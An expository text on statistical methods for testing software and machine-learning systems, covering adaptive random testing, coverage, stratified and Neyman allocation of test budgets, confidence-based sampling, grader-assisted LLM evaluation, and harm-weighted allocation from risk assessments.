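Adaptive random testing places points one at a time. Before each test, a program generates perhaps ten random candidates, measures how far each is from its nearest earlier test, and runs the most distant one. The reasoning is that failures tend to form connected regions, so an input close to one that passed will probably pass too. The method's inventors reported improvements of up to 50 per cent over random testing.

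A tester who doesn't know where the failures are can at best halve the average number of tests that random sampling needs. If the failure region takes up a share p of the input space and could be anywhere, each test rules out at most a share p of its possible positions. Finding the region therefore takes at least 1/(2p) tests on average, compared with 1/p for random sampling.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that the evidence for adaptive random testing came from simulations or from programs with unreasonably high failure rates. They also noted that the number of distances to calculate grows with the square of the number of tests. With ten candidates per test, 1,000 tests need about 5 million distances, and 100,000 tests need 50 billion. For a fast program, it's better to use that time to run more random tests. According to *Adaptive Random Testing with Qgrams*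 (2025), variants that need less computation often find fewer faults.

In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) replied to Arcuri and Briand by rejecting any conclusion about testing that is based on artificially inserted faults. The same objection would apply to the 7.5 per cent gain from equal cells.

The time needed to calculate distances matters less when a single simulated drive takes minutes. Choosing a distance measure is a bigger difficulty when testing AI systems, because two photographs of the same street can differ in almost every pixel. Each test also depends on the earlier ones, so the share of tests that fail is a biased estimate of the failure probability.

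### Coverage percentages

Coverage is the share of items on a list, such as lines of code, pairs of classes or driving scenarios, that the tests have reached. For neural networks, the items are sometimes neurons, the network's internal units, and a neuron counts as covered once a test activates it strongly enough. Arif and colleagues note that higher neuron coverage doesn't necessarily mean finding more errors, and that tests designed to raise it often use unnatural inputs. Walkinshaw and colleagues cite studies that found a similarly weak link between code coverage and the ability to expose faults.

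A coverage percentage does not measure how often each item occurs in use or how often the system fails there. Suppose a tester divides the inputs into 100 categories, runs one test in each, and all of them pass. Coverage is 100 per cent, but Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, treat the tests as roughly equivalent to 100 random draws and calculate that the result supports only the claim that the failure probability is below about 1 in 25. If one category makes up 40 per cent of use and the system fails 95 per cent of the time there, the single test in that category still has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, even though the overall failure probability is at least 0.38.

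Tests can give strong evidence of a low failure probability even when coverage is low. If five out of 50 categories make up 99.9 per cent of use, testing only those five gives 10 per cent coverage. But 3,000 failure-free tests drawn from them as they occur in use show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.002.

The coverage percentage also depends on which items are on the list. Zhao and colleagues point out that any division of a continuous parameter is somewhat arbitrary. Splitting each speed range in two can nearly halve the percentage without any change to the system or the tests. Some items may also be impossible, such as snow in hot weather, so a tester with 80 per cent coverage may not know whether the other 20 per cent could occur.

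A coverage report is still useful for finding gaps, such as the obstacle detector's missing tests in snow.

### Predicting untested combinations

The tool TestifAI measures a model's robustness to simple combinations of input changes and predicts its robustness to more complicated ones. The tester chooses kinds of change, such as blur, contrast and zoom, each with a severity from 0 (no change) to 5. The robustness score of a combination is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after it is applied. Three kinds of change give 216 combinations: one with no change, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. TestifAI tests the 91 combinations with at most two changes and predicts the scores of the other 125.

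Because changes often interact, TestifAI estimates the score for a combination of changes by training a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees, on the individual passes and failures from the simpler tests. If the changes acted independently, the tester could instead multiply their separate scores, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give 0.504 for all three together.

Arif and colleagues checked the predictions by running every combination on five models. Three classified handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, one detected objects in street scenes, and one judged whether two questions meant the same thing. They reported an overall error below 7 per cent for groups of combinations. More than 90 per cent of the individual predictions were within 0.1 of the true value, but this includes the combinations used for training. The forest was not trained on any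 combinations with all three changes at severity 3 or more, and its error for that group reached 11 percentage points on one model.

Skipping the 125 combinations cuts the number of model runs by 58 per cent. TestifAI can also stop a test early when successive batches of 100 inputs give steady scores, which increased the reduction to between 62 and 83 per cent for the four image models. Stopping early gave no further reduction for the language model. With four kinds of change, the tool needs to measure only 171 of 1,296 combinations, and the errors were comparable. Training on the simplest combinations also gave better predictions than training on the same number chosen at random.

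Several changes together can make a picture unrecognisable, and then its original label is no longer a fair test. The researchers trained a second forest to predict image quality, so that testers can exclude the worst combinations of changes. They found recognisable and unrecognisable pictures with the same quality score, so the scores are only a rough guide.

TestifAI's overall score is a plain average over combinations, so it isn't the success rate in use. Suppose a model scores 95 per cent on each of the 91 simpler combinations and 60 per cent on each of the 125 that combine all three changes. The plain average is 75 per cent. If all three changes occur together in 1 per cent of use, the model will be correct about 94.7 per cent of the time. A tester who knows the operational profile can weight the scores by it, but errors of several percentage points are too large to support a claim of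 one failure in 1,000. TestifAI is more useful for finding weak combinations that need further tests.

### Testing by scenario or by random operation

Developers of self-driving cars have to choose between driving many ordinary miles and staging situations they expect to be difficult. A scenario describes how a situation unfolds, such as a car cutting in on a motorway, and gives a range for each speed and distance, from which each test uses particular values. Zhao and colleagues observe that software engineers have long debated the same choice. Scenario testing corresponds to partition testing, which divides the inputs into parts and tests each one, while driving ordinary miles corresponds to random testing from the operational profile.

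Scenarios are most valuable for rare, catastrophic failures. Hamlet and Taylor, though critical of partition testing in general, say it is the only way to target such failures, because ordinary use may reveal them too late. A tester can work backwards from an accident to the events that could cause it, then test those events. Frankl and colleagues add that random operation has almost no chance of triggering a failure in a system that is already very reliable, so directed tests are the only realistic way to improve it further.

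Random operation tends to find the failures that users would meet most often, and it also gives an estimate of the failure probability. It is also better at finding failures than it looks. In simulations by Hamlet and Taylor that extended an earlier comparison, random testing was always at least 80 per cent as likely as partition testing to find a failure. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as one test in each of 25 parts. The simulated programs failed on roughly 4 per cent of inputs, far more than a finished product should. In further simulations, partition testing had a clear advantage only when it put extra tests where failures were likely. Whether all the inputs in a part behaved alike made little difference.

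Directed tests can find many failures without making a system much safer. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one large failure region, covering 1 per cent of inputs, and five small ones, covering 0.1 per cent each. A tester runs one directed test for each region, with a 50 per cent chance of finding each small region and a 1 per cent chance of finding the large one. These six tests have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one region, compared with 9 per cent for six random tests. But fixing what they find has only a 4 per cent chance of reducing the total failure probability from 1.5 per cent to 1 per cent or less, compared with 6 per cent for random testing. On average, the directed tests still leave a slightly lower failure probability.

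The earlier model, with a single failure region that users hit with probability q, shows when each method leaves the safer system. Random operation leaves an expected failure probability of q(1 − q)ᵗ after t tests. If scenario i gets tᵢ tests, each with probability dᵢ of hitting the region, scenario testing leaves

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × …

Suppose q is 0.001 and 1,000 tests are divided equally among 50 scenarios, 20 each. Suppose also that the failure region lies inside one scenario, and that the tests within that scenario have the same distribution as its inputs in actual use. Then d for that scenario is q divided by the scenario's share of use, and d for every other scenario is zero.

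| Scenario's share of use | d | Random tests expected there | Left by random operation | Left by scenario testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 0.2 | 5 | 0.00037 | 0.00001 |
| 2 per cent | 0.05 | 20 | 0.00037 | 0.00036 |
| 10 per cent | 0.01 | 100 | 0.00037 | 0.00082 |

Scenario testing works better than testing by random operation when the dangerous scenario is rare, because it puts 20 of the 1,000 tests there instead of about five. It works worse when the scenario is common, because random operation would put about 100 tests there. The two methods are equally effective when the scenario makes up about 1/50 of use, though giving scenarios unequal numbers of tests would change this break-even point. One sentence in the paper by Zhao and colleagues reverses the result for common scenarios, but the original analysis by Frankl and colleagues is correct.

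If a staged test on a proving ground costs 50 times as much as a random simulator test, it has to be about 50 times as likely to hit the failure region to be worth the money.

With several failure regions, the better method can change during testing. In another example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has one region with a failure probability of 0.001 and 19 with 0.0001 each. Directed tests are good at finding the large region and very bad at finding the rest. After 400 tests, directed testing leaves an expected failure probability of 0.00226, against 0.00250 for random operational testing. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, random operational testing leaves 0.0007, while directed testing remains at 0.0019. In practice a tester can't know when to switch, because that depends on which failure regions remain, and this is a reason to use both methods from the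 start.

Because retraining a neural network may cause new failures, neither formula can replace measuring the repaired system. Scenario tests can provide that measurement if the tester can reweight the results to match the operational profile. Otherwise, the tester needs a new random sample from that profile. Rerunning the scenarios that led to the repairs is not enough, because developers have already fixed the failures those tests were good at finding.

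## Dividing a test budget among parts of the input space

Weighting by share of use keeps the estimate unbiased for any division of the tests that leaves no stratum empty, so the tester can choose the division that makes the estimate most precise. For stratum i, let wᵢ be the share of use, nᵢ the number of tests and kᵢ the number of failures. The stratified estimate of the failure probability is

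p̂ = Σ wᵢ kᵢ / nᵢ

and its variance is

Σ wᵢ² σᵢ² / nᵢ

where σᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) is the standard deviation of a single pass/fail result in the stratum.

One more test in stratum i lowers the variance by about wᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the tester gains by moving a test there. At the best allocation the reductions are all equal, so wᵢσᵢ/nᵢ is the same in every stratum. For a total of n tests this gives

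nᵢ = n × wᵢσᵢ / Σ wⱼσⱼ

This is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Its standard error is Σ wᵢσᵢ / √n.

Suppose 90 per cent of conversations with the billing model are routine, 9 per cent are disputes and 1 per cent concern suspected fraud, and the model fails on 0.1, 2 and 20 per cent of them respectively. The overall failure probability is 0.0047. The standard deviations of a single pass/fail result in the three groups are 0.0316, 0.14 and 0.4. Multiplied by the shares of use, they become 0.0284, 0.0126 and 0.0040, which add up to 0.0450. Dividing 1,000 tests in proportion to these products gives routine conversations 0.0284/0.0450 of them, or 631.

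| Allocation | Routine | Disputes | Fraud | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to use | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.0021 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.0017 |
| Neyman | 631 | 280 | 89 | 0.0014 |

Proportional allocation would need about 2,100 tests to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 1,000. Fraud conversations fail 200 times as often as routine ones, but Neyman allocation gives them only about 13 times as many tests relative to their share of use, because σ grows roughly with the square root of the failure rate. If tests in some strata cost more, the tester divides each wᵢσᵢ by the square root of the cost, so a stratum where tests cost four times as much gets half as many as another with the same wᵢσᵢ. The tester can also weight strata by the harm a failure would do.

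Proportional allocation is the cautious choice, because it is never less precise than simple random sampling. The variance of a single random test splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)²

Proportional allocation removes the last sum, which comes from differences between strata. In the billing example, that sum is only 9 per cent of the total. When failures are rare, most of the gain comes from running unequal numbers of tests in the strata rather than from stratifying.

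Neyman allocation is a poor choice if the tester expects no failures. When no test fails, the upper bound on the failure probability is 3.0 times the largest wᵢ/nᵢ. This bound is 0.0030 under proportional allocation and 0.0043 under Neyman allocation. The Neyman bound is higher because that allocation gives routine conversations too few tests for their share of use.

### Pilot samples

The formula requires the failure rates, which the tester is trying to find out, but rough guesses are good enough. If the tester guesses half the true rate for routine conversations and double the true rates for the other two strata, the standard error rises only from 0.0014 to 0.0015. A bad underestimate in a large stratum increases it more. Guessing that routine conversations fail once in 100,000 times instead of once in 1,000 would leave them with 146 tests and raise the standard error to 0.0024, which is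 worse than simple random sampling.

A pilot sample can easily lead to this mistake. Suppose the tester starts with 50 tests in each stratum. There is a 95 per cent chance that no routine conversation fails. If none fails, the estimated standard deviation for routine conversations is zero, and the formula allocates no further tests to them, although they make up 90 per cent of use. The tester would report a standard error of about 0.0005, but the true figure would be about 0.0041.

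A stratum with no failures in the pilot should therefore never be treated as having a failure rate of zero. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to every stratum before applying the formula. No failures in 50 tests then counts as 1/52, or about 2 per cent. If the pilot also found one failure among the disputes and ten among the fraud cases, the final allocation would be 833, 117 and 50 tests, with a standard error of about 0.0016. This is close to the best possible, and the large stratum still gets enough tests.

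Economists have studied the same problem in experiments that compare a treated group with a control group. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) finds that estimating the allocation from a small pilot can be worse than splitting the main sample evenly. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, it is worse unless one group's standard deviation is at least 1.43 times the other's. The method also does badly when outcomes are heavy-tailed, with rare values far from the average. Pass/fail results with rare failures are an extreme case. Their kurtosis, the usual measure of heavy tails, is about 1,000 for a failure rate of one in 1,000, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

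In *When and How to Pilot*, Yamin (2026) proposes moving away from the even split only as far as the pilot justifies. For two groups, the rule calculates a confidence interval for each standard deviation and puts the midpoints into Neyman's formula. In simulations of a stratified experiment with a pilot of 30, using the pilot's estimates directly raised the variance by 72 per cent compared with the ideal allocation, while ignoring the pilot raised it by at most 5.6 per cent. Yamin's rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than ignoring the pilot. Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) observations out of a total of n, or 100 out of 1,000. That advice is for comparing two groups, and 100 tests are too few to learn much about a failure rate of one in 1,000.

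### Reusing the pilot results

Pooling the pilot with the later tests can bias the estimate. Suppose a stratum has a failure rate of 10 per cent, and the tester runs ten pilot tests and adds 90 more only if at least one fails. If none fails, the estimate stays at zero, but if the pilot has too many failures, the later tests tend to bring the estimate down. The pooled failure rate therefore averages only 6.9 per cent.

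Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured this bias on 19 question-answering systems. People had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each system's 1,000 answers, so the researchers could reveal 250 judgements at a time and compare the estimates with the full result. When they used a pilot of 50 judgements to allocate the other 200, pooling gave a bias of up to 1.8 percentage points. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95 per cent of the time did so only 75 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the system.

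A tester can avoid the bias by deciding before the pilot how much weight the pilot's results will get in each stratum, but this doesn't guarantee a better estimate. In the same experiment, an unbiased estimate of this kind beat plain proportional sampling for only one of the 19 systems, while the biased pooled estimate beat it for 14. The unbiased method's intervals were also too narrow, because it often underestimated its variance. If the test has to produce a confidence bound, it is safer to fix the allocation in advance, using results from an earlier version or a similar system.

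Gradient-based sampling replaces the pilot with a decision after every test. It starts with a few tests in each stratum, then runs each new test where it would reduce the estimated variance most. With 50 tests in each billing stratum and failure rates estimated correctly, the next test would go to routine conversations. As routine tests accumulated, each additional one would reduce the variance less, and disputes would start to get tests too. As with a pilot, a stratum with no observed failures has an estimated variance of zero, so it gets no further tests unless the estimate is corrected.

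### Signals that need no labels

Testers have some information about likely failures before anyone labels an output. A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible label, and testers can use the highest, called its confidence, as one signal. They can also compare a network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training data, because unfamiliar inputs are more likely to cause failures. For networks that predict a number, such as a steering angle, testers can train another network to compress and rebuild images, and treat any image it rebuilds badly as unfamiliar.

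The tester can use such a signal to form strata or to make some inputs more likely to be sampled. Guerriero and colleagues compared eight methods on eleven networks, nine that classified images and two that predicted steering angles. Each method chose 200 inputs for labelling, and the researchers repeated every test 30 times. The table gives the average number of failures found on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). The methods in the table used confidence as the signal, except for simple random and cross-entropy sampling, which do not use one.

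| Method | How it chooses inputs | MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every input is equally likely | 15 | 78 |
| Cross-entropy | Makes the sample resemble the whole collection | 16 | 70 |
| Gradient-based | Goes where the variance would fall most | 28 | 86 |
| Stratified | Applies Neyman's formula to the signal | 38 | 109 |
| Two-stage | Picks a group by its total signal, then any input in it | 70 | 142 |
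| Unequal-probability | Picks inputs in proportion to their signal | 70 | 144 |
| Rao–Hartley–Cochran | Makes 200 random groups and picks one input from each by its signal | 71 | 142 |
| DeepEST | Mixes random picks with picks near suspicious inputs | 81 | 136 |

With unequal-probability sampling, an input's chance of selection is proportional to 1 minus the model's confidence, so an input with 60 per cent confidence is four times as likely to enter the sample as one with 90 per cent. This is importance sampling from a finite collection, so each failure counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

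On MNIST, unequal-probability sampling found nearly five times as many failures as simple random sampling, and the two methods did not differ significantly in how well they estimated accuracy. Developers who want examples for retraining as well as an estimate therefore get far more from the same 200 labels. The advantage is smaller for weaker networks, because simple random samples already contain many of their failures. On CIFAR-100, where the networks had error rates of 34 to 43 per cent, unequal-probability sampling found less than twice as many failures as simple random sampling and gave significantly worse estimates. Stratified sampling had the best record for estimation alone, ranking among the three best methods in 22 of the 24 comparisons of estimation error.

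### Confident failures

Two-stage sampling found as many failures as unequal-probability sampling, but some of its estimates were very inaccurate. Suppose the signal averages 0.001 in a confident group with 90 per cent of the images and 0.3 in a group with the other 10 per cent. The confident group then has only 2.9 per cent of the total signal, so it gets about six of the 200 tests. To make up for this, each failure there has to count as 0.9/0.029, or about 31 failures. One failure in that group adds 15 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, and if none turns up the estimate is too low. The estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but a tester who runs the procedure once can get one that is far off.

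Unequal-probability sampling can also give a failure a very large weight, but it was more stable in these experiments, probably because it favours the less confident images within each group. Failures are more common among those images, and each failure has a smaller weight.

A network's confidence is a misleading guide for allocating tests when the network has learned something wrong. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* put the most confident 80 per cent of inputs in one stratum and split the rest into two equal strata. The high-confidence stratum got 20 per cent of the tests and the others got 40 per cent each. For three well-trained networks, the estimate's variance was between 20 and 38 per cent of that of simple random sampling. The paper then swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, so that networks learned, for example, to classify an 8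 as a 0. For these networks, the same plan had between 2.9 and 3.8 times the variance of simple random sampling.

The size of this increase follows from the formula. The networks with swapped labels failed on a little over 20 per cent of inputs. If the failure rate is 20 per cent and failures are equally common at every level of confidence, the high-confidence stratum alone contributes 0.8² × 0.16/(0.2n) to the variance, which is 3.2 times the whole variance of simple random sampling, 0.16/n.

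Cross-entropy sampling, which the same researchers recommend, was more robust. It starts with 30 random inputs and adds five at a time. For each addition, it tries 300 random groups of five and keeps the one that brings the sample's activity in the last hidden layer closest to that of the whole collection. On the networks with swapped labels, its variance was 38 to 50 per cent of that of simple random sampling. But because the sample resembles the whole collection, it also contains few failures when the network is accurate, as the MNIST results show.

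### The same methods on language models

Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, tried seven of the eight methods on DistilBERT, a small language model that they used to classify reviews as positive or negative. With 200 labels and confidence as the signal, unequal-probability sampling found 79 failures in a collection of 50,000 film reviews, and simple random sampling found 22. Stratified sampling also found 79, but it had the largest estimation error of any method, the opposite of its result on image classifiers.

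A likely reason is that this version of stratified sampling applies Neyman's formula to the spread of the signal within a stratum, not to the spread of pass/fail results. If a model is almost equally confident about thousands of reviews in a stratum, the signal varies little and the stratum gets few tests, even if the model is wrong about some of those reviews.

The failure counts for unequal-probability sampling overstate how well it does on small collections, because the method can draw the same input more than once and counts a failure each time. On a set of 1,821 sentences, it found an average of 350 failures in 800 draws, although the model's accuracy implies only about 141 failures in the whole set. Repeated draws matter little with 50,000 reviews. DistilBERT also assigns only one of two labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that write free text.

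The experiment by Liu and colleagues is closer to current practice, because an automatic grader scored complete answers and people checked some of them. They sorted each system's answers into ten strata by score and sampled from each stratum in proportion to its size. For more than half of the 19 systems, simple random sampling had over twice the mean squared error of this stratified sampling. On three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers, the error of simple random sampling was between 7 and 62 per cent higher.

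Allocating the labels unequally, based on the grader's confidence, improved the estimate for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from halving the mean squared error to raising it by 72 per cent. For the system with the worst result, the grader gave the top stratum's answers a probability of support close to one, so the number of labels there fell from 25 to five. But people found that 23 per cent of the stratum's answers had no support. Making the grader's probabilities less extreme before calculating the allocation reduced the error in 20 of 27 cases.

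Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling in five to ten score strata, with fewer strata for a small budget. This is good advice when failures are fairly common and the grader is untested. When failures are as rare as in the billing example, proportional sampling misses most of the possible gain, so it is worth looking for evidence from earlier tests that would justify an unequal allocation.

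The best allocation also depends on the purpose of the test. Unequal allocation improved the estimates for most of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system less often than proportional allocation did, in 97.2 per cent of repetitions rather than 99.1 per cent. Identifying the best system depends on the errors in the differences between systems, which can grow even when most of the individual errors shrink.

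### Many automatic labels and a few human ones

The tester can also use automatic verdicts in the estimate itself. Prediction-powered inference adjusts the human result for any visible luck in the choice of answers that people labelled:

estimate = H + b(G − g)

Here H is the share of the labelled answers that people passed, g is the share of them that the grader passed, and G is the share of all answers that the grader passed. The number b sets how far to trust the grader. Suppose that people pass 85 per cent of 200 labelled answers, and the grader passes 91 per cent of those 200 and 90 per cent of all 10,000. The labelled answers are slightly easier than average, so with b = 1 the estimate falls from 85 to 84 per cent.

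If b is fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even when the grader is poor, because random samples are, on average, as hard as the inputs they are drawn from. A good grader makes the estimate more precise. With many automatic verdicts and the best value of b, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the human and automatic verdicts. Suppose a grader catches 80 per cent of failures and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good answers. If the system fails on 20 per cent of answers, the variance falls by 56 per cent, so the tester needs fewer than half as many human labels for the same precision. If the system fails on 1 per cent, the variance falls by only 10 per cent, because most of the answers the grader rejects are good.

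Fisch and Maynez (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combine this correction with strata. They expect the combination to help most when the grader's accuracy varies between kinds of answer, since each stratum can have its own correction.

Using strata and the correction together reduces the error by less than the sum of their separate reductions, because both rely on the same scores. On the preference data, Liu and colleagues found that corrections reduced the mean squared error by 4 to 38 per cent without score strata. With ten strata, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, reduced the error by only another 1 to 3.5 per cent. Estimating b from a small sample can increase the error by more than that.

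More elaborate methods choose individual answers for human labelling according to how uncertain the grader is. One, RobustASI, was more accurate than the same procedure with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but more accurate than proportional sampling in score strata for only four. A claim that such a method saves labels therefore depends heavily on the method it is compared with. RobustASI also controls only the expected number of labels, and it went over its nominal budget in about 48 per cent of runs.

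### Choosing test questions adaptively

When answers are easy to mark, the main cost is running the model on thousands of questions. Adaptive tests reduce this cost by choosing each question according to the model's earlier answers, as some school and university entrance exams do. They usually rely on item response theory, which gives the chance of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

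where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that a question provides about θ is a²P(1 − P). For a given a, this is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly, so very easy and very hard questions provide little. The test estimates θ, asks the most informative remaining question, updates the estimate and repeats.

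*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation (2025)* reports that adaptive testing can reduce the number of questions by up to 90 per cent. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 5,600 questions, 41 questions were enough to estimate a model's ability with an average error of 0.157. For a question with a = 1 that the model gets right about half the time, an error of that size shifts the estimated chance of a right answer by about 4 percentage points.

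The savings depend on knowing a and d for every question, which takes the answers of many earlier models. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that new or safety-critical tests may have no such data, and proposes deciding during the run when there are enough results. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on more efficient ways to test language models and reports that, for several popular benchmarks, fewer than 20 per cent of the questions can give a score close to the full one. But when a new model is much better than the earlier ones, methods that rely on old answers lose some of their advantage, and random sampling can do as well. Adaptive tests also give each model different questions, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce, and they take longer because each choice must wait for the previous answer.

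Ability also differs from the failure probability. When the researchers in the 2025 experiment ranked more than 3,000 models by ability instead of accuracy, between 23 and 31 per cent of the models moved by more than ten places. A model with high ability can still fail on an easy question that users ask every day, and an adaptive test would rarely include that question for a strong model. To estimate the failure probability, the tester has to give every question in the profile some known chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly.

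## Weighting the budget by possible harm

The failure probability gives every failure the same weight, whether the billing model gets an office's opening hours wrong or tells a fraud victim that the money is gone for good. When failures differ this much, a tester needs to know how much harm each kind can do and how often that kind would be acceptable. Engineers normally determine both in a risk assessment before testing starts.

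### From a hazard to a failure-rate limit

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) works through an assessment of a small underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. In simulation, the vehicle follows a set route, recognises objects with a neural network, keeps its distance from them and returns to a docking cage. The assessment starts from a list of requirements for every mission, such as avoiding collisions and keeping a minimum distance from every pipeline.

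The next step is a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. Experts go through the connections between the vehicle's parts and ask what would happen if each signal were late, wrong or missing. For example, the object detector may misclassify an object and send the route planner a wrong signal, which can cause erratic steering, a failed inspection or a collision. The experts also list remedies, such as keeping the largest safe distance when the classifier is uncertain, or using acoustic guidance. Remedies can add new requirements, so the experts then repeat the study.

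One cause can have several consequences, so the experts write out each path as a chain of events, for example from a misclassified pipeline to a vehicle that comes too close to it. They combine chains that end in the same accident into a fault tree, with the accident at the top and the failures of single components at the bottom. Where branches meet, an OR gate means any one failure is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must happen together. Engineers can calculate the probability of the accident from the probabilities of the component failures, or start with an acceptable probability for the accident and work down to acceptable probabilities for the component failures.

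Suppose, for illustration, that the vehicle may come too close on at most one approach in 10,000. Thruster faults cause this once in 50,000 approaches. A misclassification causes it only if the acoustic guidance fails too, which happens 1 per cent of the time. If m is the chance of a misclassification during an approach, then approximately

0.00002 + 0.01m ≤ 0.0001

so m can be at most 0.008. By the zero-failure rule, 373 approaches without a misclassification would show this with 95 per cent confidence.

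The tester also needs evidence for the 1 per cent from approaches on which the classifier fails. If silt in the water affects both the camera and the acoustic guidance, the guidance might fail on 10 per cent of those approaches. The limit for m would then be 0.0008, and checking it would take 3,744 tests.

Independent backups can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. If they fail independently, the car fails to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.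 But if heavy spray blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure probability would be about ten times higher, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the 1,000 encounters would include no such case.

Only errors that can lead to the accident count towards the limit. For a network that reads traffic lights, Dong and colleagues treat a red light labelled green as safety-critical, while other errors affect only performance. The limit also depends on who or what can correct the error. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a lane-keeping assistant has a cap on its steering force, so the driver can correct any swerve. Gentle drifts out of the lane might then be acceptable once in 1,000 hours, a rate that a field test can check.

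The assessment can also supply strata. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) traces the danger of hitting a pedestrian during automated parking to measurable conditions, including heavy rain (at least 0.77 centimetres an hour), dense fog (visibility below 60 metres) and the car's speed. The paper uses these conditions to estimate how far to trust the detector while the car is driving, but a tester could also sample each combination of them as a stratum.

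### The limit at the top of the tree

Dong and colleagues compare several principles for deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the data needed for such principles.

| Principle | Requirement | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Reduce the risk until going further would take unreasonable cost or effort | Cost and effect of further measures |
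| At least as safe as existing systems | No more risk than a comparable system already in use | Record of the existing system |
| Human performance | No more harm than people cause in the same job | Error or accident rates of those people |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | No significant added risk for the people with the lowest natural death rate | Death statistics |

The first principle comes from British law and the second from French railway law, and they can give different answers. An underwater vehicle might hit pipelines no more often than human divers do, but lack a £5,000 sonar that would prevent £50,000 of expected damage. It would match human performance, but its risk would not be as low as reasonably practicable. However, the first principle gives no figure for the top of the tree until someone decides what cost is reasonable.

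Dong and colleagues favour average human performance as the target for many AI systems. Researchers studying self-driving cars have considered targets ranging from as safe as human drivers to 100 times safer. For the underwater vehicle, the natural comparison is with divers and the operators of remote-controlled robots, but data on their performance are scarce, and Dong and colleagues urge the industry to collect some. The comparison should include every kind of harm. Replacing a diver with a robot removes the danger to the diver, which could outweigh slightly more damage to pipelines.

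Better data exist for cars. Betschinske and colleagues discuss an emergency-braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. In their example, which comes from the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, false braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Engineers calculate the limit by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of these collisions. With made-up figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, the limit is one false braking in 3 million kilometres. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 9 million kilometres of driving without a false braking, if false brakings are independent and occur at a constant rate. A safety factor of two would double the distance. The benchmark is strict because most false brakings don't end in a collision, but lenient because the system can't prevent every rear-end collision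 that humans cause.

### Dividing the tests by expected harm

Let hᵢ be the average harm that a failure in stratum i does. The expected harm per use is Σ wᵢhᵢpᵢ. If the tester estimates each pᵢ by kᵢ/nᵢ, the variance of the total is

Σ wᵢ²hᵢ²σᵢ² / nᵢ

This is the formula behind Neyman allocation, with wᵢhᵢ in place of wᵢ. The best division of n tests is therefore

nᵢ = n × wᵢhᵢσᵢ / Σ wⱼhⱼσⱼ

Suppose that a failure of the billing model does 1 unit of harm in a routine conversation, 10 in a dispute and 100 in a fraud case. The shares of use are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the failure rates are 0.001, 0.02 and 0.2, as before. The products wᵢhᵢσᵢ are then 0.028, 0.126 and 0.400, so the three strata get about 5, 23 and 72 per cent of the tests. Expected harm is 0.219 units per conversation, and the failure probability is 0.0047. With 1,000 tests, the standard errors are:

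| Allocation | Routine | Disputes | Fraud | Standard error, expected harm | Standard error, failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to use | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.127 | 0.0021 |
| Neyman | 631 | 280 | 89 | 0.043 | 0.0014 |
| Weighted by harm | 51 | 227 | 722 | 0.018 | 0.0041 |
| Halfway between the last two | 341 | 253 | 406 | 0.021 | 0.0017 |

Weighting the budget by harm gives the best estimate of expected harm but makes the estimate of the failure probability almost useless. The halfway split is nearly as good as the best allocation for each estimate, so it suits a tester who has to report both.

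If the harm per failure varies within a stratum, the standard deviation of the harm per test replaces hᵢσᵢ. Suppose half of the fraud failures do 20 units of harm and half do 180. The average harm per failure is still 100, but the standard deviation per test rises from 40 to 54, so fraud cases should get even more tests.

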